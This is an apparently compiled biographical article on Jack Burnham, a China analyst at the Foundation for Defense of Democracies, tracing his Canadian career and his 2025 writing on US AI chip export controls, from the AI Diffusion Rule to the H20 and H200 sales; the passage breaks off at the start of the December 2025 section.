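# Jack Burnham: Career and Writing on China, AI Chips and Export Controls

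## Education and work in Canada before FDD

Jack Burnham is a senior research analyst in the China Program of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington. He writes about China's military, emerging technologies and science policy, and since January 2025 he has also written about American limits on the sale of AI chips to China. Before joining FDD, he earned two degrees and held two research posts in Canada. The staff biography on FDD's *Jack Burnham* page lists the degrees and posts without dates, so the chronology below is based mostly on what he published during that period.

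An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training repeats simple arithmetic across billions of numbers, and the chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips. To sell a buyer in China a chip powerful enough to fall under the rules, a company needs a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, so the government can tighten or loosen the trade without passing a law. In a piece on the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *People's Liberation Army* page, Burnham wrote about an August 2025 report that the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD would receive such licences for high-end chips. BIS had imposed its first broad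 limits on AI chips for China in October 2022, when Burnham was a master's student writing about other subjects.

His first degree was a Bachelor of Arts (Honours) in political studies from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. FDD's biography also lists the Centre for International and Defence Policy, a research institute at Queen's, among the outlets that have published him. It is unclear what he wrote for the centre. He does not appear in its list of *Policy Briefs*, which goes back to 2015 and includes an author for every numbered issue, but he may have contributed in some other format.

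### The NATO Association of Canada

Burnham then became a junior research fellow at the NATO Association of Canada, a non-governmental organisation that explains the alliance to the Canadian public. The fellowship probably overlapped with his master's at McGill, which his CV lists after it, because the association describes him on its author page as already pursuing the degree. The fellowship had ended by November 2022, when the magazine Policy Options called him a former fellow.

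Burnham wrote mainly for the Centre for Disinformation Studies, a research and outreach wing that the NATO Association of Canada set up in April 2019, partly to bring academic work on disinformation to a general audience. He wrote at least fifteen articles for the Centre. Most are short and explanatory to suit that audience, opening with a current event and then making an argument about propaganda. He also contributed three pieces to a series called NATO Field School: an interview with Kevin Rex, Canada's ambassador to the Baltic states, about the Canadian mission in Latvia; an essay on the alliance's headquarters in Brussels; and an article on how sexual misconduct scandals and the war in Afghanistan had damaged the public image of the Canadian Armed Forces.

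Burnham wrote about many subjects during the fellowship, including China. Summaries kept by the NATO Association of Canada list articles on falsehoods aimed at migrants heading for the US border, on American evangelicals and Uganda's anti-homosexuality laws, on disinformation about HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, and on the short life of the US government's Disinformation Governance Board. He also wrote about media literacy classes, the war in Tigray and the "yellow press" of the Spanish-American War.

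*Wolf Warrior-ism, Revisited*, an article Burnham wrote in 2022, some months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, compares how Russia and China use disinformation. "Wolf Warrior diplomacy", named after a Chinese action film, is a label for Chinese officials' use of threats and insults in ordinary diplomacy. Burnham argued that Russia lies for tactical ends and China for strategic ones. Moscow kept changing its justification for the war, from a lost greater Russia to an invented genocide in the Donbas to American biological weapons in Ukraine. He thought the weapons story might even be preparation for Russia to use biological agents itself. When the Chinese spokesperson Zhao Lijian accused the United States of hiding a leak at Fort Detrick, the US military's main biological defence facility, Burnham saw an attempt to make China look like a better candidate for world leadership.

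He attributed the difference to each country's position. He saw Russia as a weakening power that used falsehood to cover its use of force close to home, while China was approaching military parity with the United States and wanted recognition as a great power. This reading is plausible, but he supported it with only a handful of well-known episodes and no evidence of how many people the stories reached or persuaded. One of his examples also fits the scheme badly, because he noted that Chinese media had helped to entrench the biological weapons story by repeating it, which means that China was spreading a tactical Russian lie. He left open whether the Wolf Warrior style was only a way of exploiting Twitter or a sign of deeper dissatisfaction with the international order. The article is still the clearest early sign of his later field, because it ties Chinese conduct abroad to the modernisation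 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which became one of his main subjects at FDD.

*Short Loops and Tall Tales*, another article from the same run, is about the Chinese-owned app TikTok and reporting from Ukraine. Burnham began by noting that the app had nearly 3 billion downloads and that an estimated three quarters of its users were under 35. Heavy and shifting fighting kept many traditional reporters away from the front, and TikTok users filled the gap. They posted real and humane videos, such as one of a breakfast cooked in a bomb shelter, but also misleading ones, including old footage of Ukrainian military parades passed off as fighting in Kyiv and a "livestream" from the front made from video-game clips. Burnham argued that the app's design made the misleading videos more harmful, because short clips in an addictive feed leave viewers little chance to judge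 whether a video is genuine.

His conclusion was milder than that argument would suggest. He wrote that TikTok had mirrored the wider information space more than it had changed it, and was "merely a messenger". This is hard to reconcile with his argument that the feed made falsehoods more harmful. He also said surprisingly little about the app's ownership, given what he writes now. He identified ByteDance, TikTok's parent, as Chinese and mentioned that American lawmakers had raised concerns about its business practices, but he did not discuss whether Beijing could use the app or its data.

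The earliest Burnham article on the Association's lists is also the longest, and the most surprising beside his later work. *Nothing is Foreign Here* examines what he called the "China Threat Discourse", the belief that China's rise is a clear and present danger to the United States and the international order it leads. Burnham treated this belief as a story that Americans tell about themselves. He argued that it came from a fear of national decline and gained academic weight from two theories of great-power war, A.F.K. Organski's power transition theory and John Mearsheimer's offensive realism. In Burnham's summary, both theories hold that states seek dominance in order to set the rules, so a rising power and a declining one are likely to fight.

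Burnham's main evidence was a comparison with Japan. Japan's economy grew by nearly ten per cent a year between 1959 and 1970, about the rate China reached after its reforms of 1978. The United States had encouraged both booms and then became alarmed by them. In the 1970s and 1980s, amid stagflation and after defeat in Vietnam, politicians of both parties called for protection against Japanese goods, and Washington restricted imports of Japanese cars. Burnham thought Donald Trump and Joe Biden were doing much the same with China, using the fear of decline to sell trade wars and "competitiveness" laws to voters. Japan never overtook the United States. He wrote that China might not either, since its army had not been tested in combat and its economy could still stall at middle income, and that the fears about it "may similarly be found meritless".

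The obvious objection is that Japan was an American ally that hosted American troops, while China is a military rival. Burnham partly addressed this by acknowledging that China's growing nuclear arsenal and ocean-going navy made it a broader challenge than Japan had been. But he kept to his thesis, concluding that adversaries are "produced in part by ideology and imagination". Readers who know only his work for FDD would probably not guess that he wrote the essay. It is also hard to reconcile with *Wolf Warrior-ism, Revisited*, which treats China's ambition to displace American leadership as real, not as a product of American storytelling. He probably wrote the two texts only months apart and has not explained the difference. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been trying out a style of analysis taught in graduate schools.

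### McGill and the *Policy Options* article

Burnham earned a Master of Public Policy (MPP) at McGill University's Max Bell School of Public Policy. McGill's notice *Canada's national security institutions have fallen woefully behind* (2022) dates his *Policy Options* article of the same title to 3 November 2022, the only firm date in this part of his career. The notice calls him an MPP candidate, so he finished the degree after that.

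The article in Policy Options, the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy, reported on a panel discussion at McGill about the future of national security. The speakers were Jennifer Welsh, who holds a research chair at McGill, Ali Dizboni of the Royal Military College of Canada, and Vincent Rigby, a visiting professor at the Max Bell School. Burnham combined their remarks to argue that Canada was unprepared for a world in which great-power rivalry abroad and extremism at home feed each other.

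He began with the international side, where rivalry between the United States and China resembled the Cold War but without fixed blocs, and much of the Global South had stayed neutral over Ukraine. Welsh thought these loose alignments were dangerous because Russia was weakening the taboo on nuclear weapons. She also argued that the US-China rivalry had upended the multilateral institutions through which Canada had long worked. Burnham concluded that Canada should stop thinking of itself as a global "middle power", accept that it was a junior member of a Western bloc re-forming around the United States, and commit more firmly to that bloc. Looser groupings such as the Arctic Council could help in minor ways.

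His domestic example was the "Freedom Convoy", the protest that occupied central Ottawa in early 2022 and blockaded the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, a major trade link with the United States. The protest arose from a local grievance but had foreign money behind it. Dizboni traced extremism on the right and the left to long-standing social problems as well as the pandemic, so the article's remedies include lower income inequality, electoral reform, more open government and an effort to break contacts between violent extremists and the police and military.

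Burnham's most concrete proposal was a national security council in cabinet that would assess Canada's position in regular reviews, modelled on Britain's integrated review of foreign, defence and development policy. Canada had no permanent cabinet-level body for national security and, as Rigby pointed out, had not revised its national security strategy since 2004. Burnham conceded that a council could become too bureaucratic, but argued that it would improve decisions across departments and serve as a visible body that could talk to the public between crises. He thought this would reduce the suspicion of secrecy that feeds misinformation. Ottawa created a National Security Council in July 2023, but no evidence connects that decision to the article.

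Because the article reports on a panel, it is an uncertain guide to Burnham's own views. He credited some points to speakers and made others in his own voice, including the case for the council, but even there he was drawing on Rigby. The article does show a change of emphasis. Disinformation, the sole subject of the NATO Association articles, is now one problem among several, and US-China competition frames the argument. The article appeared less than a month after BIS issued its October 2022 chip rules but does not mention them.

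### The China Institute

After McGill, Burnham worked at the China Institute at the University of Alberta, a research centre on China and its relations with Canada. The university's *Jack Burnham* page describes him as a recent MPP graduate. FDD and the *Jack Burnham* page on The Cipher Brief, a national security news site that has since published him, both give his title at the institute as senior policy research analyst. Neither gives dates for the job.

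This is the least documented part of his career. Searches found no China Institute report, brief or commentary under his name. FDD's biography lists The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, among his outlets, but searches found no article by him there either. Analysts at such institutes often write for internal readers or without a byline, so the lack of results is little indication of how much he produced.

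According to his FDD biography, the only source for this work, Burnham wrote and led several war games at the China Institute for senior figures in government and the private sector. In a war game, players act as governments, armed forces or companies and respond to a crisis that the organisers reveal in stages. The writer chooses the crisis and the options open to the players. There is no public record of the games' topics, dates, participants or any findings. If the biography is right, this was more senior work than the student articles, and it put him in front of officials and executives before he moved to Washington.

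His stated interests shifted over these years, according to the biographies attached to his work. At the NATO Association of Canada, they were Canadian foreign policy, US politics and Middle Eastern security. In November 2022, his Policy Options biography listed Canadian foreign policy and international security. By the time he reached the University of Alberta, his interests were defence policy, great power competition and US foreign policy in the Indo-Pacific, and no longer included Canada. His writing had begun to shift before his biographies did. One of his last articles for the Centre for Disinformation Studies was about the US Marine Corps' Force Design 2030 plan and its focus on the Indo-Pacific. It appears just below the essay on China and Japan and the Tigray piece on the NATO Association of Canada's list, which runs from newest to oldest. His articles hardly cover the Middle East,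 although it was one of his declared interests.

Burnham's available texts from before FDD mention semiconductors only once, in a passing clause in *Nothing is Foreign Here*. He wrote that American policymakers wary of China had acted to separate strategic industries, "such as the semiconductor industry", from it. He did not go on to discuss chips, export controls or BIS. He used cars as the example in his comparison, though the chip dispute between the United States and Japan in the 1980s would have suited it well. The war games or unpublished work at the China Institute may have touched on the subject, but no public evidence of that survives.

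## The post at FDD, co-authors and outlets

FDD works on national security and foreign policy and had revenue of about $24 million in 2023. It describes itself as a nonpartisan research institute and says it takes no donations from foreign governments and has shared its expertise with every administration from George W. Bush's to Trump's. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from tax and limits how much it may lobby. Its founders set it up in 2001 as Emet, Hebrew for "truth", to improve Israel's image in North America, and broadened its mission after the attacks of September 11, though FDD says it began shortly after the attacks.

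Outsiders describe FDD as hawkish. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, says it favours an activist foreign policy, a confrontational approach to China, Russia and Iran, and continued support for Israel and Ukraine. Others call it neoconservative. It is best known for opposing the Obama administration's nuclear agreement with Iran. John Mearsheimer, whose theory of great-power war Burnham discussed in *Nothing is Foreign Here*, counted FDD as part of the Israel lobby in 2007. FDD can fairly be called "nonpartisan" in the narrow sense that its staff criticise presidents of both parties. Burnham, for example, called the Trump administration's December 2025 decision on chip sales a "pay-to-play scheme". But FDD's analysts start from the view that Beijing is an adversary.

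### The lobbying arm

FDD's executives formed a separate body, FDD Action, in 2019. It is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of non-profit that can lobby without the limits placed on charities. On 21 April 2026, it announced its support for a bill that would let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose export control rules themselves and put them to a vote among the agencies within 30 days (FDD Action, 2026). It had already endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, on exports of AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Both Acts had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee earlier that year. The Chip Security Act is meant to counter diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden buyer through a third party or country.

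By 17 June, FDD Action was urging Congress to put a longer list of measures into the 2027 defence bill. Besides the two chip bills, it wanted limits on Chinese firms' cloud access to American AI computing power, tighter allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and penalties for copying American AI models by querying them on a large scale.

Burnham has written about most of these subjects, sometimes at almost the same time as FDD Action. FDD Action endorsed the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, on 2 April 2026, and FDD published his brief on the bill the next day. Both were responding to the bill's introduction in Congress, so the timing is not evidence of coordination. All his published job titles are at FDD, not FDD Action, but the link is relevant when weighing his recommendations to Congress because his employer's sister organisation lobbies for very similar ones.

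### The China Program and Burnham's place in it

FDD groups much of its work under three "centers on American power": the Center on Military and Political Power, the Center on Economic and Financial Power, and the Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation. FDD's *China Program* page describes the program's experts as working "as part of" the three centers and lists topics including illicit finance, supply chains, cyber threats, military developments and human rights.

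Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, chairs the programme. FDD's *Matthew Pottinger Named Chairman of China Program* (2021) dates his appointment to 13 July 2021. Craig Singleton, the senior director, runs the programme. According to the 21st Century China Center's *Craig Singleton* profile, he is a former US diplomat who worked on China and North Korea, with an emphasis on AI and on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. He also teaches a course on Chinese grand strategy at Stanford. Burnham is one of only eight experts the programme lists. Several of the others are much more senior, including H.R. McMaster, the retired general who was Trump's national security adviser.

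Burnham had probably joined FDD by January 2025. A web index first recorded the address of his author page at The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine, that month. The surviving copy of the page lists FDD as his employer but dates from November 2025, so the January record is strong evidence only that the magazine had a page for him. His writing on American chip controls also starts in January 2025, which makes a later arrival unlikely. It is unknown how long he had been at FDD by then.

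Burnham started at FDD as a research analyst. He still had that title on 10 November 2025, when he and Duncan Lazarow published a brief on China's ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. He was a senior research analyst by 10 December, when FDD published his brief on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Trump had just agreed to let China buy. Several outside author pages are out of date and still list his old title.

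His stated interests changed again at about this time. His biography at The National Interest describes his work on China's military, "including emerging technologies, force posture, and strategic culture". FDD's current version replaces force posture and strategic culture with science and technology policy. Neither version mentions export controls or chips.

He still appears to hold the post. The China Program's staff list included him in a copy with contents as late as November 2026. However, staff lists can lag behind departures, and the latest signed piece found in searches is a brief from 16 July 2026, *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk*. Four months is a long gap because he had been publishing about three items a week that spring, but the search results may just be incomplete.

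Burnham has no formal tie to FDD's Center on Economic and Financial Power. He is not on its list of experts, and his staff page mentions only the China Program. FDD's statement that its China experts work as part of its three centers describes how it is organised, not an appointment. The *Center on Economic and Financial Power* page lists export controls, sanctions, tariffs and investment screening among the economic tools the center wants to strengthen. The center's staff also write about chips. Susan Soh, one of its listed experts, published a brief with Noah Munk in August 2026 on a Taiwanese prosecution for smuggling servers containing Nvidia chips. Burnham is one of several people at FDD who cover the subject, and he comes to it from the study of China, not from sanctions or trade law.

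### Briefs, comments and op-eds

Most of Burnham's publications are policy briefs, which at FDD are short, signed analyses of a news event. His briefs open with a single line, often a joke, then report the event with its date and source, explain the background, and usually end with recommendations for Congress or the administration. His brief of 28 April 2026 on the extradition of Xu Zewei, a Chinese national accused of state-sponsored hacking, begins, "After a long search, the law finally caught up to the laptop." In his July 2026 brief on chip sales, Burnham (2026) closed by asking Congress for more oversight of high-end chip sales to China and stronger controls on Japanese and Dutch chipmaking equipment that relies on American technology. The briefs appear within days of the event, which makes them a useful record of his views at a given moment. The quick turnaround leaves little time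 for original research, and many briefs start from a report by Reuters, the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal.

Burnham's less visible work includes public comments, the written submissions that American agencies commonly invite from anyone when they propose or issue a rule. FDD lists about ten of these and similar submissions with his name on them between May 2025 and May 2026. Only two are directly about chips. The earliest, dated 15 May 2025, is on the AI Diffusion Rule, which set tiers of countries and quotas for buying AI chips, and one from April 2026 is about barring certain semiconductors from federal purchases. Another, from August 2025, is about imports of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels and chips. The rest cover submarine cables, broadcast ownership, connections between telephone networks, research funding, student education, call centres and biotechnology.

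Op-eds are opinion articles for outside publications. They give Burnham more room for an argument than a brief does. FDD reposts them on its site, so its lists include all three forms.

### Six weeks of bylines

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) list for 3 April to 15 May 2026 gives a good idea of the mix of Burnham's work. Eighteen of its twenty items carry his byline, eleven written alone and seven with colleagues. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at FDD, wrote the other two, one alone and one with Emmerson Overell. Judging by their titles and opening lines, Burnham's eighteen items divide as follows.

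| Main subject | Items | Written with others |
|---|---|---|
| AI and chips | 5 | 1 |
| Taiwan's defence and energy | 3 | 1 |
| China and the Iran war | 3 | 2 |
| Japanese and Philippine defence | 2 | 0 |
| Cyber espionage and Chinese cellular modules | 2 | 1 |
| American drones | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese pressure on foreign courts | 1 | 1 |
| The Trump-Xi summit in Beijing | 1 | 0 |

AI and chips form the largest group, but its five items are under a third of the total. Three concern export controls: the brief on the chipmaking equipment bill, a brief on Commerce Department letters to American chipmaking firms, and an article on chip smuggling, the only item mainly about the illegal trade in AI chips. The fourth is about American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, working together against Chinese theft of their models. The fifth is the comment on federal purchases.

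None of the eighteen is mainly about the PLA, the first interest listed in his biography, though it appears as the threat against which Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines are arming. This may be due to the timing, since the United States was at war with Iran and Trump was about to visit Beijing. An earlier stretch of FDD's list, from 26 November 2025 to 23 January 2026, also has eighteen items by Burnham, seven of them co-authored, but it includes briefs on the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, Chinese military exercises around Taiwan, and Chinese fighters that trained their radar on Japanese jets. Three of these items are clearly about AI or chips, and a fourth, on Chinese access to American supercomputers, arguably is too.

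In these two samples, between a sixth and a little over a quarter of his output is about AI or chips. He is a generalist on China who writes about chips whenever Washington changes the rules, which it did often in those months. His breadth helps him connect a chip sale to what the Chinese military is doing, but he has had less time for the technical and legal detail than a full-time specialist would.

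### Co-authors

Singleton and Montgomery are the most senior of his regular co-authors. Singleton signed the AI Diffusion comment with him, along with filings on polysilicon and submarine cables. The two also wrote two pieces on China's support for Iran in April 2026. Montgomery is also on the China Program's list, and FDD's *Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation* page lists him as the center's senior director. His work with Burnham mostly covers physical and digital infrastructure, including Taiwan's energy supply and the risks of Chinese-made cellular modules, which connect devices to mobile networks. He also signed the comments on polysilicon and on federal semiconductor purchases.

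Annie Fixler and Jiwon Ma are experts at the cyber center. Fixler joined Burnham and Singleton in the December 2025 filing on connections between telephone networks. Ma worked with Burnham on the broadcast ownership filing and on a November 2025 brief about suspected Chinese hackers who attacked the Congressional Budget Office during a government shutdown. Sophie McDowall co-wrote two opinion pieces with him that month, one on competition with China in space and one defending CyberCorps, a federal scholarship program for future government cybersecurity staff. The lists described here include no piece on chips or AI that he wrote with any of the three.

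Leah Siskind's work with Burnham is all about AI. She signed the AI Diffusion comment with him, Singleton and Johanna Yang. She also co-wrote a brief with him, dated 26 November 2025, on research suggesting that political factors may lead models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to produce insecure code. Lazarow was Burnham's most frequent co-author in late 2025. Apart from the brief on China's ban on foreign AI chips, they wrote about military and diplomatic subjects, including Philippine missile purchases, China's dispute with Japan over Taiwan, and the security of Chinese electric buses in Europe.

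The co-author with the closest institutional link to export controls is Angela Howard, an expert at the Center on Economic and Financial Power. Her one piece with Burnham in these lists is about a court in Kazakhstan that jailed 19 activists who had protested against Beijing's policies, not about export controls. Burnham was the sole author of most of his chip articles for FDD in these months, so they are a better guide to his own views than the comments, where nobody outside FDD can tell who drafted what.

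### Outside outlets, the press and Congress

Burnham's outside articles have appeared mainly in policy and security publications. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, has published one, *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, which FDD lists under 15 April 2026. The Cipher Brief has published two, the article on space with McDowall from early November 2025 and one about gaps in American trade restrictions on China. The second refers to new export limits of 26 March. The year is probably 2025, because the article is listed below the space article on his author page.

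His work for the remaining outlets is harder to date. The National Interest has had a page for him since at least January 2025. The New York Sun calls him a contributor, but its page for him shows no articles under the biography. FDD's biography also lists the New York Post but gives no title or date.

News outlets have occasionally quoted Burnham. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, interviewed him about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to meet American limits on sales to China. A White House spokesperson had told the outlet that the H20 was far from the most advanced American technology and that Chinese competitors already existed. Burnham agreed that it was not Nvidia's most powerful chip but argued that it was still valuable to China because it was "the exact type of chip that is used for inference", the stage at which a trained model answers users.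 The outlet described him as a research analyst, so the interview probably took place before December 2025.

Searches found no testimony by Burnham to Congress. More senior colleagues do testify, including Singleton, who appeared for FDD before the House Committee on Homeland Security during the Congress that began in January 2025.

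## Writing on chip exports in 2025: from the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200 sales

Burnham's earliest known article on American chip controls came out on 14 January 2025, the day after the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had mainly targeted sales to China, but Chinese firms could get round a ban by buying through a third country, so the new rule covered almost the whole world.

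### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept full access to advanced chips. China and Russia were in the bottom tier and could not buy them. More than 100 countries in between each faced a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*. This middle group included some close American partners. Jeffrey Bean's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* lists Israel, India, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Singapore, along with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

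The quotas had exceptions. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count toward the national total. Governments could negotiate larger allowances with Washington, and a data-centre operator that met American security standards could become a "validated end user" with better access to chips. American firms that met the standards could also export more chips, but they had to keep part of their computing power in the United States.

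Burnham described this system in FDD's *‘Safeguard the Most Advanced AI Technology’* (2025) and urged the incoming Trump administration to finalise the rule. He also wanted screening of American investment in China, limits on the materials and software used to make chips, and agreements with allies to restrict sales of chips and models. His reasons were that the PLA was putting AI into its weapons and command systems, and that under military-civil fusion a chip sold to a Chinese company might end up being used by the armed forces. He did not discuss the drawbacks of the quotas for countries in the middle tier.

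He also treated the rule as a proposal, which was not quite right. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect while the agency is still accepting comments. Its main requirements were due to apply from 15 May, as WilmerHale lawyers explained in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), so the quotas would have begun unless the new administration acted to stop them.

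The AI company Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule in a comment to the government, arguing that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, argued that the rule's quotas would isolate American firms from world markets and create openings for Chinese competitors. In the first months of 2025, Burnham firmly sided with Anthropic.

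### Emirati investment and G42

On 10 April 2025, in The Cipher Brief's *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security*, Burnham and Johanna Yang raised the same concern about foreign investment in the United States. The UAE had committed in March to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment plan covering data centres, chip manufacturing and energy. Burnham and Yang objected that Emirati technology companies were too close to Chinese ones. Their main example was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with links to Microsoft and OpenAI. They wrote that G42 kept ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company blacklisted by Washington, and that a House committee had accused G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, of running firms that helped China's military. They again asked the administration to finalise the AI Diffusion Rule.

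That remedy does not fit the complaint very well. Emirati investment in a Texas data centre does not send chips to China, and the rule would not have stopped it. The rule would have capped the Emirates' chip imports, which are a separate risk. This risk grew in May, when Trump toured the Gulf and American companies announced a series of deals there, including a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* defends the deals, arguing that they could tie the Gulf states to American technology and direct their capital toward American AI.

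Burnham wrote about G42 again on 29 October, after the Financial Times reported on American intelligence from 2022. The intelligence suggested that G42 had given Huawei technology that the PLA then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), Burnham acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed but suggested that Washington consider suspending technology transfers to the Emirates and revoking existing export licences. The news site Middle East Eye reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew the PLA would use the technology.

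The brief's title calls the transfer new, but the intelligence was three years old. Since then, G42 had promised to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, one of the concessions the Biden administration required before Microsoft could invest. Burnham mentioned the promise in October, but in April he and Yang had left it out and written that G42 "made no changes" to address concerns about its ability to share American technology with China. FAI's *Notes from the UAE* also describes G42's stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance as past holdings. The missile report, if true, is serious evidence about G42's conduct before the promise, but it does little to show whether the company has kept it.

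The Trump administration loosened chip rules for the Gulf in 2026. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* criticises that decision on grounds close to Burnham's, that China may find it easier to use American chips through data centres in the region.

### From tiers to conditions

On 13 May 2025, two days before the quotas were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it later. FDD's public comment, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is dated 15 May, the last day for comments, and still treats the rule as active. The comment, which FDD credits to Burnham, Singleton, Siskind and Yang, cites Burnham's articles five times, including a brief of 4 March on China's use of third countries to get round the controls.

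The four authors asked BIS to tighten controls on risky destinations and relax them for partners that met its conditions. They made six recommendations:

1. Extend the cybersecurity standards for certified data centres to the systems around them, such as contractors' networks, and revise the standards as threats change.
2. Give priority to countries that screen foreign investment, both in AI development and in sensitive uses such as health care and critical infrastructure.
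3. Give priority to countries whose export controls match American ones, and widen supply-chain checks to secondary components near data centres and laboratories.
4. Give priority to countries that protect their research, judged by their funding rules, student visa screening and campus security.
5. Give priority to countries that support American foreign policy interests. The authors cited Israel and Ukraine as partners whose military use of AI could help the Pentagon.
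6. Give priority to countries with an open market for AI and regulations similar to those of the United States.

Investment screening, export controls and research security directly affect whether chips or know-how reach China, while support for American foreign policy and American-style regulation have much less effect. Under these criteria, a country could keep its chips out of China and still lose priority because it regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

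Burnham's own brief, FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), came out the next day. In it, he conceded that the rule's "rigidity" would have hampered allies trying to build their own AI industries, a problem he had not raised in January or April. He still thought the rule would have done a good deal to keep advanced technology from China, and that dropping it left gaps for Chinese buyers. He wrote about the licensing gap in 2026.

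He proposed instead that Washington publish its security conditions and let any customer that met them buy "freely". The conditions, all taken from the comment, were investment screening, matching export controls, research security and alignment with American foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, had also looked for a middle course that month, but it wanted to keep the tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips to bargain with undecided states. Burnham's plan is fairer to a country that Washington has put in the wrong tier. But it removes the quota, which would have limited the loss if chips leaked from a country that had passed the checks. It also depends on BIS being able to judge the research security and investment laws of dozens of countries.

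One passage in the brief is probably wrong. Burnham wrote that new BIS guidance recommended practices that might breach existing controls, including letting Americans help train Chinese AI models. BIS actually warned in the guidance that such help could require a licence if the model was for military or weapons use. The full title of WilmerHale's client alert describes the guidance as raising the risk for AI-related exports.

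### The H20

After May, Burnham wrote less about third countries and more about sales to China. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025. In a brief that month on a House inquiry into Nvidia, Burnham and Yang (2025) also asked Congress to reverse cuts to the National Science Foundation and called for faster permits for data centres. On 15 July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume.

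Burnham and Miles Kershner, an FDD intern, called this a mistake the next day in FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). They argued that China could not yet make chips capable of training leading models. This left its companies short of computing power, as DeepSeek had publicly admitted. PLA units had also chosen American chips over Chinese ones because they performed better. H20 sales would ease these shortages while China's own chipmakers caught up.

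Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while always staying a step ahead of what Chinese firms could build. He expected Chinese companies to keep buying, whereas Burnham thought they would use American chips only until they had their own. An opinion writer in The Hill quoted the July brief to argue against Lutnick.

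A White House spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the licence requirement ensured H20 sales did not undermine national security. Burnham and Kershner argued that the requirement existed only "on paper", because the administration had said it would grant the licences automatically.

Later evidence partly supports their claim about the PLA. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Daniel Castro argued against the controls but acknowledged a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies had sought advanced Nvidia chips. These cases don't prove that the PLA obtained the chips, but they do suggest that it finds the Chinese alternatives lacking. The July brief is less reliable on the chips themselves. It describes the H100 as formerly "export-compliant", although Washington had restricted its sale to China since 2022. The October brief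 on G42 wrongly assigns the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign buyers, to the Treasury. Neither error affects his argument much, but his technical and legal details are worth checking elsewhere.

On 11 August, Trump confirmed that the US government would take a 15 per cent cut of Nvidia's H20 sales to China, according to Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute.

### Beijing's ban on foreign chips

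Contrary to Lutnick's hopes, China's internet regulator ordered large companies in September to stop buying Nvidia processors, and on 5 November the government banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30 per cent complete could not acquire any, while the government would decide case by case whether projects further along could keep theirs.

In FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), Burnham and Lazarow read the order as a sign that Beijing now believed its own industry could fill the gap. They also saw a constraint in that Chinese chips were still slower than American ones, which meant data centres had to split each task across more of them and use more electricity. They overstated the ban's effect when they wrote that it cut one of China's last remaining dependencies on American chips for AI, since by their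 own account leading Chinese companies were still struggling without better Western hardware.

They recommended tighter controls on what China needs to make its own AI chips: chip design software; equipment for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit; and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. They also wanted Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to adopt the same export rules, so that China could not buy from another supplier. This was a sensible response to the ban, because if Beijing is turning away American chips anyway, restricting the inputs China still lacks becomes more important relative to limiting chip sales.

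### The H200 and the two December articles

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS formalised the decision on 13 January 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

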